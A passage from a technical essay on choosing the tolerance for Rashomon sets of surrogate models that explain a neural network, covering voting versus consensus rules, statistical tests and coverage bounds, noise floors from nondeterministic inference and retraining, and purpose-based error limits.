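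A higher threshold helps only if there are few inputs. With ten inputs, ten surrogates can produce the same kind of circle with 90% support for every step. To rule out circles of k inputs, the threshold must be above (k − 1)/k. Each of the k steps then fails in fewer than 1/k of the surrogates, so at least one surrogate would have to satisfy all k steps, which is impossible. For the 15 inputs in the house price models, the threshold would have to be above 93.3%.

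Even when majority-supported claims don't form a circle, readers can't safely combine them. If 90% of surrogates rank income above savings and 90% rank savings above age, as few as 80% may rank income above age. Ten claims could each hold for 90% of the surrogates without any surrogate satisfying all ten. The consensus rule avoids this because every surrogate in the set has every invariant on the list.

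The result of a vote also depends on how we count surrogates, as with the Rashomon Importance Distribution. Dai and colleagues treat two models as the same if they make the same predictions, whereas an algorithm that lists trees may count them separately. Suppose five trees use income and make identical predictions. Two other trees don't use income, and their predictions differ from those of the five and from each other. The share using income is 71% if we count every tree, but 33% if we count trees with identical predictions only once. The consensus rule gives the same answer either way, because duplicates can't create or remove a counterexample.

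In a large set, most of the votes may also come from the least faithful surrogates, the ones that the complaint was about. This happens when nearly all the members lie close to the cut-off, as they do when any labelling is allowed. Giving better surrogates more weight would reduce this effect, but the weights would be at least as hard to justify as a tolerance.

For linear surrogates, a simple majority vote on a weight's sign can be useless. In the earlier loan network example, the best surrogate gives savings a weight of 0.2. The Rashomon set is an ellipse centred on the best weights, so every surrogate has a mirror image with the same loss. If one gives savings a weight of −0.01, its mirror image gives it 0.41. Every surrogate with a negative weight on savings therefore has a partner with a positive one, and in some pairs both weights are positive. Measured by area, 97% of the surrogates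 have a positive weight at ε = 0.01, and 67% do at ε = 0.1. At every tolerance, most surrogates have the same sign as the best one, so the vote adds no information beyond the best surrogate's sign.

Laberge and colleagues defend unanimity on two grounds. The technical one is that it keeps rankings consistent. Other methods can repair the contradictions in a majority ranking, but then it is hard to explain why the final result includes a particular comparison. With unanimity, a comparison is included exactly when all good models agree on it.

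They also argue that a dissenting model within the tolerance is still a good model. The researcher has already judged its performance satisfactory, so it is enough to call the claim into question, however many models support the claim. They prove that unanimity is a cautious version of averaging and never contradicts it. If all good models rank one input above another, averaging the models or their rankings gives the same order.

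This defence is convincing when we ask whether faithfulness supports a claim about the network. From the number of surrogates that use income, we learn a lot about the class of surrogates but little about whether the network uses it. But the defence depends on a reasonable tolerance. With ε at six points, the tree that approves everyone would count as a "good" surrogate in the first example, and it would be absurd to let that tree veto a claim about the network.

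The remedy is to lower the tolerance. Unlike outvoting the tree, this applies the same standard to every claim. If a researcher excludes one surrogate because it disagrees with the network too often, she must also exclude equally unfaithful surrogates, including those that contradict claims she would rather reject. If the dissenting surrogate is one of the most faithful, as it was in the toy problem with five networks, no reasonable tolerance will remove it.

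## Setting the tolerance from sampling and validation error

Researchers measure faithfulness on a sample of inputs, so any measured difference between two surrogates is partly due to chance. One principle for setting the tolerance is therefore to make it wide enough that it never excludes a surrogate for a difference the evaluation data can't distinguish from chance.

Significance tests and likelihood thresholds turn this principle directly into a tolerance. They are meant to produce a set that contains the surrogate that would be best over all inputs. Coverage bounds instead start from a tolerance the researcher has chosen and widen it until the set computed from the sample is very likely to contain every surrogate that would meet the original tolerance over all inputs.

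### Testing whether two surrogates differ

Many studies use a conventional tolerance, such as 1% of the loss. Paes, Cruz and colleagues (2023), in *On the Inevitability of the Rashomon Effect*, developed a framework that uses a statistical test instead. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, apply it as follows:

1. Find the model with the lowest error in the sample.
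2. Compute a 95% confidence interval for its true error rate.
3. Find the lowest error rate whose own interval lies entirely above that one.
4. Keep every model with an error below that rate.

They use Clopper-Pearson intervals, which come from the exact probabilities of each possible number of errors. The same steps work for surrogates, with disagreements in place of errors. If the best tree disagrees with the network on 40 of 1,000 inputs, its interval runs from 2.9% to 5.4%. The interval for a tree that disagrees on 69 inputs starts at about 5.4%, so the tolerance is about 6.9% minus 4%, or 2.9 percentage points. That is too large to assert "uses income", whose critical tolerance was 1.5 points in the earlier example.

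Lockfisch's team studied medical image classifiers, using five datasets and four network architectures. For each of the 20 combinations, they trained 50 models that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. Accuracies within a combination differed by up to 16%, yet all but two of the 1,000 models were indistinguishable from the best in their combination. The two exceptions weren't the extreme cases, and would probably have gone unnoticed without a test.

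The test's tolerance depends heavily on the number of images. The table gives the results on the test images for one architecture, ResNet50.

| Dataset | Test images | Lowest error | Error at which a model becomes distinguishable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 156 | 9.6% | 21.8% |
| Retinal scans | 1,000 | 9.1% | 13.1% |
| Blood cells | 3,421 | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Abdominal CT | 8,825 | 5.2% | 6.2% |

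The ultrasound models may differ in quality although no difference was detected, because a test on so few images can miss even a large one. A researcher could therefore enlarge her Rashomon set just by testing on fewer inputs.

How much a small sample matters depends on what she wants to claim. Under the consensus rule, admitting a worse surrogate can only remove invariants, so a small sample makes her list shorter but not less reliable. But if she wants to claim that many equally faithful surrogates contradict each other, as Lockfisch and colleagues say of their "equally valid" models, a small sample can make this seem true even when some of the surrogates are clearly worse.

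The interval method also misses differences that a better test would find. When two equally faithful surrogates are tested on separate samples, their 95% intervals fail to overlap only about 0.6% of the time, while a test at the 5% level would wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. Lockfisch and colleagues acknowledge that comparing intervals isn't a formal test and may miss small differences, but they use the method because it is simple and the intervals are easy to draw.

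### Comparing surrogates on the same inputs

A researcher normally tests all her surrogates on the same inputs, and comparing them input by input makes differences easier to detect. Suppose again that the best tree disagrees with the network on 40 of 1,000 inputs, and that the best tree without income disagrees on 55. If they share 30 of those disagreements, there are 10 inputs where only the first tree disagrees with the network and 25 where only the second does. The other 965 inputs don't help decide which tree is more faithful.

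If the trees were equally faithful, each of those 35 inputs would be equally likely to count against either tree, and a split at least as uneven as 25 to 10 would occur 1.7% of the time. This is McNemar's test, and at the usual 5% level it excludes the tree without income, which the interval method kept. If the two trees never disagreed with the model on the same input, the split would be 55 to 40. A split at least that uneven would occur about 15% of the time, so the test would keep the tree.

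Lockfisch's team also tried McNemar's test. For one architecture on abdominal CT scans, the interval method had kept 48 of the 50 models. McNemar's test couldn't distinguish six of the other 49 models (12.2%) from the best one on the test images.

That figure probably overstates how many of the models are worse. The best model in a sample usually ranks first partly through luck, so comparing the others with it on the same sample exaggerates its advantage. If a researcher took 50 equally faithful surrogates, picked the one with the lowest loss, and tested the others against it at the 5% level, she would wrongly exclude roughly 30% of them.

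To show that two surrogates are nearly equal, she needs an equivalence test. It assumes that they differ by at least some margin and concludes that they are equivalent only if the data rule that out. The margin is itself a tolerance, and the test doesn't determine it. In the example with 30 shared disagreements, a 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points. The trees are therefore equivalent within a margin of three points, but not within two, even though McNemar's test shows that one is better than the other.

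### Confidence sets for the best surrogate

Statisticians have developed methods that take the luck of the winner into account. A model confidence set is a set of models that contains the best one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Several models may tie for best, so Kim and Ramdas (2025), in *Locally minimax optimal and dimension-agnostic discrete argmin inference*, distinguish three guarantees:

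- **Weak coverage:** the set contains at least one of the best models with 95% probability.
- **Pointwise coverage:** each of the best models has at least a 95% chance of being in the set.
- **Uniform coverage:** the set contains all of the best models with 95% probability.

The consensus rule needs more than weak coverage. Suppose two trees tie for best, and only one uses income. A set that contains only the tree with income satisfies weak coverage, but it makes "uses income" look like an invariant. With pointwise coverage, the tree without income is missing at most 5% of the time, so a researcher checking that one claim has at most a 5% chance of wrongly asserting it. If she reports every claim that holds throughout the set, she needs uniform coverage to limit the chance that any of them is false of one of the best trees.

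Hansen and colleagues introduced a well-known model confidence set in 2011. It aims for uniform coverage, but Kim and Ramdas report that it tends to produce very wide sets and is extremely slow to compute. Kim and Ramdas's own method aims for pointwise coverage. It splits the inputs in half so that a rival chosen partly by luck on one half doesn't carry that luck into the comparison on the other. For each surrogate, it uses the first half to find the strongest rival and the second to measure how much worse the surrogate does than that rival on each input. It excludes the surrogate if the average difference is more than 1.645 times its standard error.

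With 1,000 inputs in the second half and the disagreements from the earlier example, the tree without income would be 1.5 points worse than the best tree, with a standard error of 0.59 points, so the method would exclude it. In large samples, the guarantee holds for any number of candidates, even if they make very similar mistakes.

*Honest Inference for Stochastic Optimization* gives another recent method that allows for ties and highly correlated models. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* builds confidence sets from cross-validation, which repeatedly fits models to part of the data and tests them on the rest.

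 *Honest Inference*, from 2025, also lets the variability of the losses change from one observation to the next. The method in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation*, from the same year, is most useful when data are scarce, whereas a researcher studying a network can usually test surrogates on fresh inputs. (*Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) uses held-out data for a different purpose, to find the tolerance at which an ensemble of the models predicts best.)

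Testing surrogates one by one is impractical when the class contains billions of trees. In *Model Class Selection*, Cecil and Mentch (2025) instead test which classes contain a model as good as the best from any class. They designed the method to test whether simple models can match complicated ones, but it can also be used to study invariants. A researcher can put all the trees that use income in one class and those that don't in another. If the test rejects the class without income, she can conclude that the best tree uses income.

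In the version of their method that needs less computation, she fits the best tree from each class on one part of the data and compares the two trees on the rest. She can also require the difference to exceed a margin. To show that the critical tolerance of "uses income" is above one point, her estimate of 1.5 points must exceed one point by at least 1.645 standard errors. This takes about 3,800 test inputs if the pattern of disagreements stays the same.

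The method works only if the fitting procedure finds a tree close to the best in its class. If it finds a poor tree without income, the gap looks too large, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that every good tree needs income. The same can happen if she keeps too little data for fitting. In their experiments, Cecil and Mentch never make the test set larger than the training set.

### Widening the tolerance to cover the whole set

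Suppose the researcher wants to find the properties common to all trees that disagree with the network on at most 5% of inputs. A tree that stays within this limit over all inputs may exceed it in her sample. She can allow for this by using a higher limit in the sample.

Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2026), in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, prove how much higher it needs to be. For losses between 0 and 1, the ceiling must rise by

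√(ln(C/δ) / (2n))

Here n is the number of inputs in the sample, and δ is the accepted probability of missing any surrogate that belongs in the set. C is an upper limit on how many surrogates belong there. The total number of surrogates in the class is always a safe choice for C.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, implies that the chance of one surrogate's sample loss exceeding its true loss by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²). The chance that this happens to at least one of C surrogates is therefore at most C·exp(−2nt²). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for t gives the formula.

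With a million surrogates and δ = 0.05, the 5% ceiling rises to 14.2% at n = 1,000 inputs and to 5.9% at n = 100,000. If the network approves 90% of applicants, the 14.2% ceiling admits the tree that approves everyone. That tree uses no features, so no claim about which features matter can hold for every admitted surrogate. The 5.9% ceiling still admits the tree without income, at 5.5%. Excluding that tree takes about 336,000 inputs.

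The bound is conservative, partly because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable losses possible, as if a surrogate disagreed with the network half the time. For a tree that disagrees on 5% of inputs, a sharper inequality of the same type gives 0.045 instead of 0.092 at n = 1,000. Multiplying by C also doesn't account for similar trees tending to have similar sampling errors. Overestimating C matters less because the formula depends on its logarithm, so raising C from a million to a trillion increases the result only from 0.092 to 0.124.

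Donnelly and colleagues estimate the size of the Rashomon set from separate data and use the estimate for C, which makes the guarantee approximate but accurate in large samples. They also add the largest complexity penalty that any model could receive. If each leaf adds 0.01, a tree with eight leaves has a penalty of 0.08, so this adjustment can matter almost as much as the sampling error. A researcher who can list trees by disagreement alone doesn't need the adjustment.

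The formula assumes a fixed ceiling. If the researcher instead measures excess loss from the best tree in her sample, that tree's loss may also be misleadingly low. Allowing for errors in both directions roughly doubles the adjustment, to 0.187 at n = 1,000.

For a single claim chosen in advance, C can be 1. If "uses income" is not an invariant, at least one tree that does not use income meets the ceiling over all inputs. The researcher wrongly asserts the claim only if her sample excludes every such tree, which is no more likely than excluding any given one of them. The adjustment at n = 1,000 then falls to 0.039, and about 60,000 inputs are enough to assert "uses income" in the example.

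Fisher and colleagues use a similar argument to find the range of any numerical property across the Rashomon set. The sample only has to retain the surrogates with the lowest and highest values, so their formula contains 2 instead of C. They measure loss relative to a model chosen in advance, and for label disagreement their adjustment is 2√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), or 0.086 at n = 1,000. This adjustment applies when the researcher can read the property, such as the weight on income, exactly from the surrogate. The increase in loss from scrambling an input must also be estimated from the sample, which requires a further correction. Fisher and colleagues consider the resulting intervals too wide to be practical.

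### Thresholds from a likelihood

With the right tolerance, the range that Coker and colleagues compute for a regression coefficient equals a profile likelihood interval. To compute such an interval for the weight on savings, a statistician fixes that weight at some value and chooses the other weights to best fit the data. The interval contains every value at which this fit isn't significantly worse than the best fit overall.

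For a linear surrogate, the method treats the gap between the network's output and the surrogate's as independent, normally distributed noise with variance σ². Fixing a weight at zero raises the average squared error by some amount c, which lowers the log-likelihood by nc/(2σ²). By a result called Wilks' theorem, if the true weight is zero, twice that drop exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time in large samples. The tolerance is therefore

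ε = 3.84σ²/n

If the critical tolerance of "the weight on savings is positive" in the sample is above this ε, the property is an invariant. Under the same condition, a statistician would reject the hypothesis that the best surrogate's weight is zero or negative. So at this tolerance, calling a property P an invariant amounts to rejecting "not P". However, the test concerns only the surrogate that would be best over all inputs, so it doesn't show that every surrogate nearly as good also has P.

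In the earlier loan example with two correlated inputs, the best linear surrogate left a variance of 0.384 unexplained. The critical tolerances were 0.0076 for "w₂ is positive" and 0.008 for "w₁ exceeds w₂". They depend only on the weights and the correlation, so they would be the same with a lower unexplained variance, such as 0.1. The table gives the 95% thresholds for both variances.

| Unexplained variance | Claims covered | n = 50 | n = 250 | n = 1,000 |
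|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.384 | One | 0.0295 | 0.0059 | 0.0015 |
| 0.384 | All at once | 0.0460 | 0.0092 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | One | 0.0077 | 0.0015 | 0.00038 |
| 0.1 | All at once | 0.0120 | 0.0024 | 0.0006 |

With a variance of 0.1 and 50 inputs, the threshold for one claim is just high enough that "w₂ is positive" no longer holds for all surrogates. With 1,000 inputs, that claim holds by a wide margin in every row.

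The threshold of 3.84 is right for a researcher who chose one claim before looking at the data. The ellipse it produces contains the best surrogate's pair of weights only about 85% of the time. If she examines many claims about the weights and reports the ones that hold, she should use 5.99, the corresponding threshold for two weights. At n = 250 and a variance of 0.384, "w₂ is positive" and "w₁ exceeds w₂" both hold with a threshold of 3.84 but not with 5.99. With 20 weights, the threshold is 31.4, about eight times 3.84.

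The noise variance usually has to be estimated from the same data. For that case, Coker and colleagues express the tolerance as a proportion of the best surrogate's loss. With two weights, it is 8.4% at n = 50 and 0.39% at n = 1,000. They also suggest choosing a proportion directly, such as 10%. At n = 1,000, that is about 26 times what sampling error alone would justify, so it needs another justification.

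The likelihood threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the coverage bounds shrink more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n. Fisher and colleagues call this slower rate a disadvantage of their bound, but point out that the bound doesn't require a large sample or a known form for the likelihood.

Those assumptions are a serious weakness when the target is a network. The same input always gives the same gap between the network and a linear surrogate, so the gap isn't noise. Sampling inputs at random makes the gap vary, but its size can still depend on the input. In the earlier example where the network outputs x², the best line is flat and the gaps are largest when x is far from zero, where inputs also have the most influence on the slope. The slope's true sampling variance is 10/n, five times what the likelihood method assumes, so the method's "95%" interval contains the correct slope of zero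 only about 62% of the time. A researcher can avoid this by estimating the sampling variance directly, for instance by drawing several fresh samples and refitting the line to each.

### When the network can label unlimited inputs

A researcher can query the network as often as she likes, so she can reduce all of these allowances for sampling error by adding inputs. The table shows the allowances in percentage points of disagreement for different numbers of inputs. The best tree disagrees with the network on 4% of inputs, and the paired-test figures are based on the pattern of shared disagreements used above.

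| Method | 1,000 inputs | 100,000 inputs | 10 million inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired test against one rival | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Overlapping intervals | 2.9 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Coverage bound, fixed ceiling, a million trees | 9.2 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Coverage bound, excess over the best tree, a million trees | 18.7 | 1.9 | 0.19 |

If the inputs of interest form a finite list, such as every prompt in a benchmark, the researcher can eliminate sampling error by running the network on all of them. In other cases, the supply of realistic inputs may limit how many the researcher can test. For example, a network will classify any scan, but someone still has to supply scans that look like those of real patients.

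Parikh separates the statistical sources of the Rashomon effect, such as finite samples and noise, from structural and procedural ones. More queries remove only the error from finite samples. In the earlier example of a network that adds two inputs, 20,000 queries would give a paired test about a 94% chance of distinguishing the two best single-split trees, one for each input. The property "uses only the first input" would then have strong statistical support, even though it results only from limiting the trees to a single split.

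Sampling error therefore sets a minimum for the tolerance, and a researcher with enough realistic inputs can bring that minimum as close to zero as she likes. If she still wants to treat the two trees as equally faithful, she needs a reason other than a shortage of data.

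## Setting the tolerance from a noise floor or from the purpose

Even when sampling error is negligible, a researcher may want to treat two surrogates as equally faithful although one scores slightly higher. Her reason must then be some other kind of noise or how she plans to use the explanation.

### Which differences noise can explain

Parikh sorts the reasons that many good models exist into three kinds. Statistical multiplicity comes from small samples and noisy outcomes, and it fades as data accumulate. Structural multiplicity remains no matter how much data of the same type one collects, for example because several solutions fit equally well or because the data lack an important variable. Procedural multiplicity comes from the analyst's choices, such as stopping an algorithm early or considering only simple models.

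A noise floor is the size of difference that some named source of variation produces by itself. It can justify ignoring only the statistical kind, where chance could have reversed the order of two surrogates. Structural ties need no floor, since the 85 perfect circuits in the small XOR network are all in the Rashomon set at a tolerance of zero. (Missing variables are rarely a problem for surrogates, because the researcher can usually see every input the network receives. The imitations of COMPAS, which lacked most of its inputs, are an exception.)

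Procedural differences are the easiest to mistake for noise. For example, the 1.6-point gap between the two best single-split trees would be the same in every large sample. Parikh notes that when analysts exclude the true model from their class, they tend to find many approximations that fit about equally well. A researcher who limits herself to readable surrogates excludes it deliberately, which may be the main reason other surrogates fit almost as well as hers.

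### Why a network's labels are unusually clean

For models of data, label noise is a major source of multiplicity. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* traces the connection in four steps:

1. Random errors in the labels increase the variance of each model's loss.
2. Because of the extra variance, models that fit the training data well tend to do worse on new data.
3. Analysts notice this during validation and switch to a simpler class of model.
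4. In a simpler class, good models make up a larger share of the total.

To support the third step, the researchers flipped labels at random in four datasets. The more labels they flipped, the shallower the trees that cross-validation selected. For the fourth step, they computed the share of good models on 19 datasets and found that it fell as the class became more complex. Noise also had an effect when the class stayed fixed. With trees of depth four, the number of good trees tended to rise as the researchers flipped up to 25% of the labels.

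The first step is easy to check with some algebra. Suppose there are two labels and each one flips with probability ρ. A model that was wrong on a share L of the clean labels is now wrong on

L(1 − ρ) + (1 − L)ρ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)L

With ρ = 10%, a tree's error rate rises from 4% to 13.2%, and the variance of its loss triples, from 0.038 to 0.115. Gaps between models also shrink. A second tree's error rate rises from 5.5% to 14.4%, so the gap between the two trees falls from 1.5 points to 1.2.

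A tolerance of ε on the noisy labels therefore admits the same models as a tolerance of ε/(1 − 2ρ) on the clean ones. In *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, Boner, Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for training that penalizes complexity. Training on noisy labels with a penalty of λ selects the same model, in expectation, as training on clean labels with a penalty of λ/(1 − 2ρ). *A Path to Simpler Models* cites figures of 8.0% to 38.5% for label noise in real datasets. If that noise were uniform, a tolerance of one point on noisy labels would be equivalent to 1.2 to 4.3 points on clean labels.

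When the labels come from a network, ρ is zero or nearly zero because the same input gives the same output. Both formulas then leave the tolerance and the penalty unchanged, and the path from noise to many good models fails at its first step. Parikh also observes that the Rashomon set tends to shrink when a complex function without noise generates the labels. But the fourth step still applies. The researcher chose a simple class because she wanted to read the result, and simple classes have a larger share of good models whether or not noise prompted the choice.

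A regression result in *Model Selection and Averaging* (Cui and Yang, 2026) also has a threshold that disappears when the noise does. It concerns a sequence of linear models, each of which adds one input to the last. The new coefficient measures what that input contributes beyond the earlier ones. Estimating it from n noisy observations adds σ²/n to the expected error, where σ² is the noise variance, and removes the square of the coefficient. When the inputs are in order of importance, adding one is worthwhile only if its squared coefficient exceeds σ²/n. With σ² = 1 and 1,000 observations, an analyst can reasonably ignore coefficients smaller than about 0.03. When the target is a network's outputs, σ² is zero, so the threshold is also zero.

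### Running the same network twice

In practice, a network's outputs contain a little noise. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. On a busy server, that order depends on how many other requests the machine is processing. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial language models can give different answers to the same question even when set to always pick the likeliest token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 such runs on one input produced 80 different outputs.

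The noise floor depends heavily on the number format. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four language models under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For one reasoning model, the standard deviation of accuracy on a mathematics contest across the 12 setups was about nine percentage points in a common 16-bit format and zero in a 32-bit format.

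*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compares two 16-bit formats on identical hardware. Repeated runs in the same format matched exactly, but 49–100% of answers differed between the formats, depending on the model and the benchmark. The differences began where two tokens had almost the same score. In one model, 59 of 100 answers diverged, and in 30 of those the top two scores were exactly tied in one of the formats. Once one token differs, the model is continuing a different text, so the rest of the answer often changes too.

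These figures would be a misleading noise floor for a surrogate that predicts one token at a time. Karvonen and colleagues avoided the cascade by giving a second run the text from the first, with the same random seed, and checking whether it would choose the same next token. For two models with eight billion parameters, the choices matched about 99% of the time. If each token had an independent 1% chance of differing, 63% of 100-token answers would contain at least one difference. A researcher who scores surrogates on complete answers therefore needs a much larger allowance than one who scores single tokens on fixed text.

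For a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the match depended on what changed between the runs:

| Change from the reference setup | Matching tokens |
|---|---|
| None | 100% (rounded) |
| Model split across four GPUs | 98% |
| Older type of GPU | 97% |
| Different software for running the model | 95% |
| Cached values compressed to 8 bits | 96% |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 93% |

The changes in the first four rows are supposed to be harmless, while Karvonen's team treated the last two as faults for their method to detect. But changing the software altered more tokens than compressing the cache did. Karvonen's team excluded that software from their main baseline and wrote that users have to decide which differences to accept as numerical noise. A researcher who measures a noise floor this way faces the same decision, and including the other software would raise her floor from at most 3% to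 5%.

The earlier limit for changed observations also applies to changed outputs. If two runs of a network disagree on 0.1% of inputs, the gap in loss between two surrogates can change by at most 0.2 points, and would usually change by less because some changes cancel.

A researcher who runs the network herself can often remove this noise. *EigenAI* (2026) reports 10,000 runs on two separate machines with the same type of GPU, all identical to the last bit. Between GPU types, the scores differed by about 10⁻⁷. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that determinism slowed its software by 34% on average. So a large rerun floor often means that someone chose speed over determinism, and it is a weak reason for a large tolerance.

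### Retraining the network

Training the network again from a new random seed produces much larger differences. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* reports on pools of 100 networks trained to classify images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, accuracy within a pool had a standard deviation of at most half a point. Yet in some pools, at least two of the networks within three points of the best disagreed on about half the images. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the share of such images was usually below 20%.

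Those percentages count every image on which any two networks in the set disagree, so they aren't comparable with a surrogate's disagreement with a single network. Lockfisch and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that two independently trained copies of a network disagree about as often as each one is wrong, if they are well calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches how often they are right. The networks were about 86% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 93% accurate on Fashion-MNIST, which suggests that pairs disagree on about 14% and 7% of images.

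Some of the disagreement that appears to come from retraining may be noise from rerunning the evaluation. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examines a procedure that labels training problems by difficulty, using a language model's sampled answers. With 32 answers per problem, the researchers compared the sets of problems selected using models trained from different seeds. The number of problems in both sets, divided by the number in at least one, was 0.75. It was only 0.80 when they evaluated a single trained model twice. Rerunning the evaluation without retraining therefore produced about 81% as much disagreement as changing the seed.

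A noise floor measured only by changing the seed can also be too low. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) studies how often predictions change between models trained on different samples of data. Averaging models trained on resampled data reduced these changes in every train-test split the researchers tried, but averaging networks that differed only in their seeds did not consistently help. If a bank retrains on each month's new applicants, it should measure the floor by changing the data as well as the seed.

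The original labels also vary, because whether a borrower repays is partly luck and the same borrowers could have produced different labels. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) illustrates this by fitting three linear classifiers to three draws of labels for the same points, and four of the points change sides between classifiers. This noise limits what anyone can learn from the data about borrowers, but it doesn't affect how well a surrogate matches a finished network. A tolerance equal to the label noise would also be too loose. In the earlier example of a network that approves 90% of applicants, even a tolerance of eight points, the low end of the reported range, would admit the tree that approves everyone.

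### This network or networks like it

Suppose retrained copies of a network agree with it on 96% of inputs. Surrogate A uses income and matches the network on 98.5% of inputs, while surrogate B doesn't use income and matches it on 97%. Both surrogates match the network more often than a retrained copy does, but that doesn't show that the 1.5-point difference between them is noise.

If the claim is about this particular network, it would be a mistake to set the tolerance by how often separately trained networks disagree. On 10,000 applicants, surrogate A disagrees with the network 150 times and surrogate B disagrees 300 times. Anyone who repeats the comparison on the same applicants will get the same counts, and training another network doesn't change them. Even if a second network disagrees with this one more often than B does, that doesn't make B faithful to this one.

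If A is the best surrogate in its class and B is the best without income, the critical tolerance for the property "uses income" is 1.5 points. If the sampling and rerun errors are small, the researcher can set the tolerance ε to 1 point and report that every good surrogate of this network uses income.

The 4% matters if she wants to make claims about networks trained in the same way. A surrogate that disagrees with a copy on 1.5% of inputs can disagree with the original on at most 1.5% + 4% = 5.5%. The set of all surrogates within 5.5% of the original therefore includes every surrogate that imitates a copy as well as A imitates the original. A's own disagreement is 1.5%, so this set has a tolerance of four points, exactly the disagreement between the original and its copies. Any property that holds throughout the set also holds for all those surrogates of the copies, and she doesn't have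 to fit a single one of them. (If some copies disagree with the original on more than 4% of inputs, she needs a larger tolerance to cover them.)

"Uses income" fails this test because B is in the set, but that doesn't prove that B imitates the copies as well as A does. With two labels, B's disagreement with a copy is calculated as it is for two surrogates of one network: 3% + 4%, minus twice the share of inputs on which B and the copy both disagree with the original. If they overlap only as much as chance would produce, B disagrees with the copy on 6.8% of inputs and A on 5.4%, so A's lead is almost as large as before.

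The order could also reverse if most of B's errors are on borderline applicants, whose labels also tend to change when the network is retrained. If the overlap is 2.5% of inputs for B and 0.5% for A, B disagrees with the copy on 2% and A on 4.5%. The copies agree on 96% of inputs in both cases, so the researcher can't use that figure to determine which case she is in. She has to score A and B on several copies, or preferably search for the best surrogate with and without income for each copy. When training a copy costs millions of dollars, the four-point tolerance is a cautious substitute, although she still needs at least one copy to measure it.

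The same surrogates can serve different purposes, with a different tolerance for each. A rejected applicant wants to know about the network that rejected them, while a bank that retrains its network every month may care more about what the current network will have in common with next month's.

### The largest error that wouldn't change a decision

A tolerance can also come from the decision the explanation is meant to inform. Suppose a company publishes a surrogate of its loan network, and an auditor can run the surrogate but not the network. The surrogate's approval rate is 17 points higher for men than for women, and a third of applicants are women. If the surrogate disagrees with the network on a share d of applicants, the bound on group gaps given earlier implies that the network's gap is at least 17 points minus 3d.

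If the regulator investigates any gap above five points, the auditor can recommend an investigation as long as d is below 4%. If the regulator's limit is 15 points, d has to be below about 0.7%. In general, with a smaller group that makes up a share a of the population, a surrogate's gap g and a legal limit t, the decision is safe when

d < a(g − t)

The 4% ceiling is absolute, so if the best surrogate disagrees on 1.5% of applicants, the ceiling corresponds to an ε just under 2.5 points.

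In other cases the limit depends on how many errors people can correct. Suppose a bank wants a paper decision tree for days when its computers fail, and these failures affect 2,000 applicants a year. If the staff can find and correct 100 wrong decisions a year, the tree may disagree with the network on up to 5% of these applicants. Trees that disagree on 4.0% and 4.7% are both good enough, so the bank can choose the one that is easier to use. Stating the loss in units that people understand also helps. A homeowner can judge an extra error of $200, as in the study of house prices by Laberge and colleagues, more easily than an increase in squared error.

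### Limits of acceptability in environmental modelling

Hydrologists have argued for decades about how good a model has to be. Their models of rivers and soils have many adjustable parameters, and very different settings can match the measurements about equally well, which they call equifinality. In a manifesto on equifinality, Beven (2005) warned that modellers who search for an optimum risk avoiding important questions about whether a model is acceptable at all. In one example, he judged a soil acidification model with 12 varying parameters by whether its predicted concentrations were within acceptable limits at several points in time.

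To apply limits of acceptability, a modeller first estimates how wrong each measurement could be. If a gauge reads 100 cubic metres of water per second and could be off by 10%, the limits are 90 and 110. The modeller then runs the model with a very large number of random settings and keeps those whose predictions are within the limits. Because the modeller sets the limits before the first run, nobody can adjust them to make a preferred model pass. Like an absolute ceiling on the loss, the method can reject every setting.

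The approach grew out of a method called GLUE (generalised likelihood uncertainty estimation), which weights models by informal scores of how well they fit. Critics objected that these scores don't come from a statistical model of the errors, so the uncertainty ranges have no clear probability. Beven (2011), in *On the colour and spin of epistemic error*, reports that different scores give rather similar ranges when the models can cover the observations. The ranges differ more when a model's structure prevents it from matching some of the observations. Surrogates usually have this limitation. For example, a tree of depth three can't reproduce a large network, however well someone fits it. The choice of score is therefore likely to matter more for surrogates than for a well-specified river model.

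Modelers may also be tempted to widen the limits when too few models pass. In one application to river flow and phosphorus, keeping the best 1,001 of five million runs meant widening the limits to 5.3 times what the measurement errors justified. The limits were then based on the model's performance, which they were supposed to test.

A researcher studying a network has almost no measurement error, so limits based on it would reject nearly every readable surrogate. She can still fix the limits in advance, but base them on what the surrogate is for. For example, a bank might require a surrogate's approval probability to be within two percentage points of the network's for applicants near the cut-off, and within ten for everyone else. This protects the decisions most likely to change, which a limit on average error might not do.

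### Can a practical margin support a claim about the network?

One might object that purpose is the wrong kind of reason for choosing a tolerance. The bank can tolerate 5% errors in its backup tree, but a tree with 4.7% disagreement is still less faithful than one with 4.0%. If the network relies on income, it does so whether or not that matters to anyone's decision.

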